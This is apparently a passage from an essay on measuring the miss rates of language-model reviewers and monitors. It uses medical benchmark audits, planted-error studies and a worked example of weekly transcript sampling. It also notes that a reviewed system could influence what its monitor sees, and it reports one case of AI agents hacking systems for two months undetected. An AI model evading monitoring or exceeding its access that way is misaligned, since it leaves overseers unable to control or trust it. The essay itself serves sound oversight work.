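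| Source of the answers | Cases relabelled | Extraction errors according to the classifier | Extraction errors according to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50 | 2 | 22 |
| Four other models | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 250 | 6 | 38 |

The classifier found at most six of the 38 errors the author identified. Over half of the 38 came from GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers often exceeded the length limit, so the classifier would have looked much better on a sample without that model. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how to label these incomplete answers. The classifier attributed nine of the 50 GPT-OSS-120B cases to the dataset, but it must also have labelled at least 11 of the 22 extraction errors as answers that were actually wrong.

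The classifier and the author agreed on 82.8% of the labels, but a program that labelled every answer "really wrong" would have agreed with the author on 84.4%. When one label is much more common than the others, overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a classifier finds the rare ones.

### Audits that read only the flags

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can calculate medical scores. A language model examined each of 1,047 answers five times. An answer counted as a "Likely Error" if at least four runs found a clinically significant fault, and as "Passed" otherwise. A physician then checked seven of the likely errors, but the methods describe no similar check of the answers that passed.

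Reading seven flags can show whether the model's criticisms make medical sense, but it can't reveal errors that the model missed. The four-out-of-five rule also makes missed errors more likely. Suppose each run has a 70% chance of detecting a particular error, independently of the others. At least four of the five runs would detect it only 53% of the time, so the audit would miss it nearly half the time. A simple majority rule would catch it 84% of the time but raise more false alarms. Runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent, and an error that the model can't detect will be missed under either rule.

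The next stage partly made up for this. The same model recalculated all 1,047 answers without seeing the originals, which could expose errors the first stage had missed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves, and agreed with 74% of the recalculated answers but only 20% of the originals. Ye and colleagues had chosen those 50 from the cases where the two answers differed most, so the result shows which answer to trust when they differ widely, but not how often both are wrong in the same way.

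An audit can also produce a figure that looks like a miss rate but measures something else. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, Chang and Zhu (2026) examined a project that planted 69 errors in 47 synthetic Japanese care notes. For 22 of the notes, reviewers were shown the planted errors as suggestions. They confirmed 22 errors, rejected nine and added 79 concerns of their own. A standard scoring program would count the confirmed errors as detections and the added concerns as misses, giving a sensitivity of 22/(22 + 79), or 22%.

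But the suggestions came from the project's own list of planted errors, and the records contained no output from an automated judge for those cases, so the 22% would have been the same however well a judge performed. The program also returned a perfect score when it had nothing to score.

Chang and Zhu recommend keeping separate records of the planted errors, everything the judge reported, people's decisions about those reports, and what people found in their own search. That search must follow a documented method if it is to be used to calculate a miss rate. The record of the judge's output must also include items where it reported nothing. If a service stores only flags, reviewers can't draw a random sample of passes or distinguish a pass from a crash.

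### How transcripts differ from scans

Later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that screening missed, but AI transcripts have no equivalent of a cancer registry. Outsiders sometimes notice the harm, but even serious harm can go unnoticed for a long time. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's agents hacked through multiple systems for two months without anyone realising. A chatbot that gives bad advice in private may never cause a complaint, so for many kinds of problem, the only way to find misses is to read transcripts that the automated review passed.

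Transcripts can also be too long to read in full. Zeng and colleagues kept only the first 600 characters of each sampled message, so in 73 of 551 cases the language model did not see the words that had triggered the flag. By their figures, the model upheld only about 22% of these flags, compared with 40% of those whose trigger it could see. An audit should record how much of each transcript the reviewing model and the person actually read. Auditors who save time by reading only the model's summary risk automation bias and miss whatever the model overlooked.

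Transcript length also affects the miss rate. If one message in 1,000 contains a missed problem, and such messages are scattered at random, about 4% of 40-message transcripts contain at least one. The same misses can therefore look about 40 times rarer when counted per message than per transcript. Sampling whole transcripts is simplest, because messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

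"Something wrong" is also harder to define than a tumour. In the study of mistreatment, the moderation classifier's harassment and hate categories covered only 10% of the messages that the word list had flagged. Anyone who reports a miss rate for transcripts should name the problems that people looked for. Auditors can check each transcript against a written list of problems and also note anything else that worries them. The service can track the miss rate for the listed problems over time, and the auditors' notes may reveal a problem that belongs on the list.

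The reviewing model may share blind spots with the model it reviews. In the chemistry study, OpenAI made both the model that extracted the records and the one that judged them. Human readers can miss the same things as a machine, as in LungIMPACT, but a person reading a transcript, unlike another copy of the model, at least wasn't trained the same way. Misses also may not be random if the system under review can affect what the reviewer sees.

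Automated reviews of text are in some ways easier to check than those of medical scans. A service that keeps its transcripts can run an improved reviewer over all the ones it previously passed, and when somebody finds a miss, it can search for similar ones within hours. A hospital can also rerun software on old scans, but it often has to call patients back to learn whether a new flag is right, while a flag on a transcript can often be checked by reading the transcript.

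### One week with a million transcripts

Suppose a service produces a million transcripts a week. A language model flags 1,000 of them, passes 997,000 and fails to process 2,000. Auditors have time to read 500, which at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, or a working week for two people. They divide the 500 into four groups, and other staff deal with the remaining flagged transcripts.

| What the auditors read | Number read | Transcripts with a problem | What the result supports |
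|---|---|---|---|
| Passes drawn at random | 300 | 0 | Up to 1% of passes, about 10,000, could contain a problem |
| Passes that a second model finds most suspicious | 100 | 4 | At least four misses, but no miss rate |
| Flags drawn at random | 50 | 30 | Between 45% and 74% of flags are right |
| Unprocessed transcripts drawn at random | 50 | 0 | Up to 6%, about 115, could contain a problem |

The service could honestly report:

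- The model reviewed 998,000 of the million transcripts and flagged 1,000. It failed to process the other 2,000.
- People read 300 passed transcripts at random and found none of the problems on the list. As many as 10,000 of the week's passes could still contain one, or more if the readers overlooked any.
- A targeted search of another 100 passes found four problems that the model had missed.
- People confirmed 30 of the 50 flags they checked.

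It could not report that it had reviewed every transcript, that the four misses were the only ones, or that the model catches most problems. If 60% of the flags are right, the model found about 600 problems. The passes could contain up to 10,000 more, so the model's sensitivity could be as low as 6%. "At least 99% of passes are correct" would be a fair description of the random sample, but if problems were rare, it would be little evidence that the model can find them.

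Results improve if the service reads 300 random passes every week and combines the weekly samples. The table assumes that the model correctly flags 600 problems each week and that people find no misses in the samples.

| Period | Random passes read | Most misses per week | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 300 | about 10,000 | 6% |
| 13 weeks | 3,900 | about 770 | 44% |
| 52 weeks | 15,600 | about 190 | 76% |

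A year of samples with no misses is unlikely, and a single miss can greatly change the estimate. If the first 300 randomly sampled passes included one miss, the 95% interval would run from about 80 to 18,400 misses among that week's passes. A service that changes its reviewing model every three months would also never reach the last row, because it would have to start a new random sample for each model.
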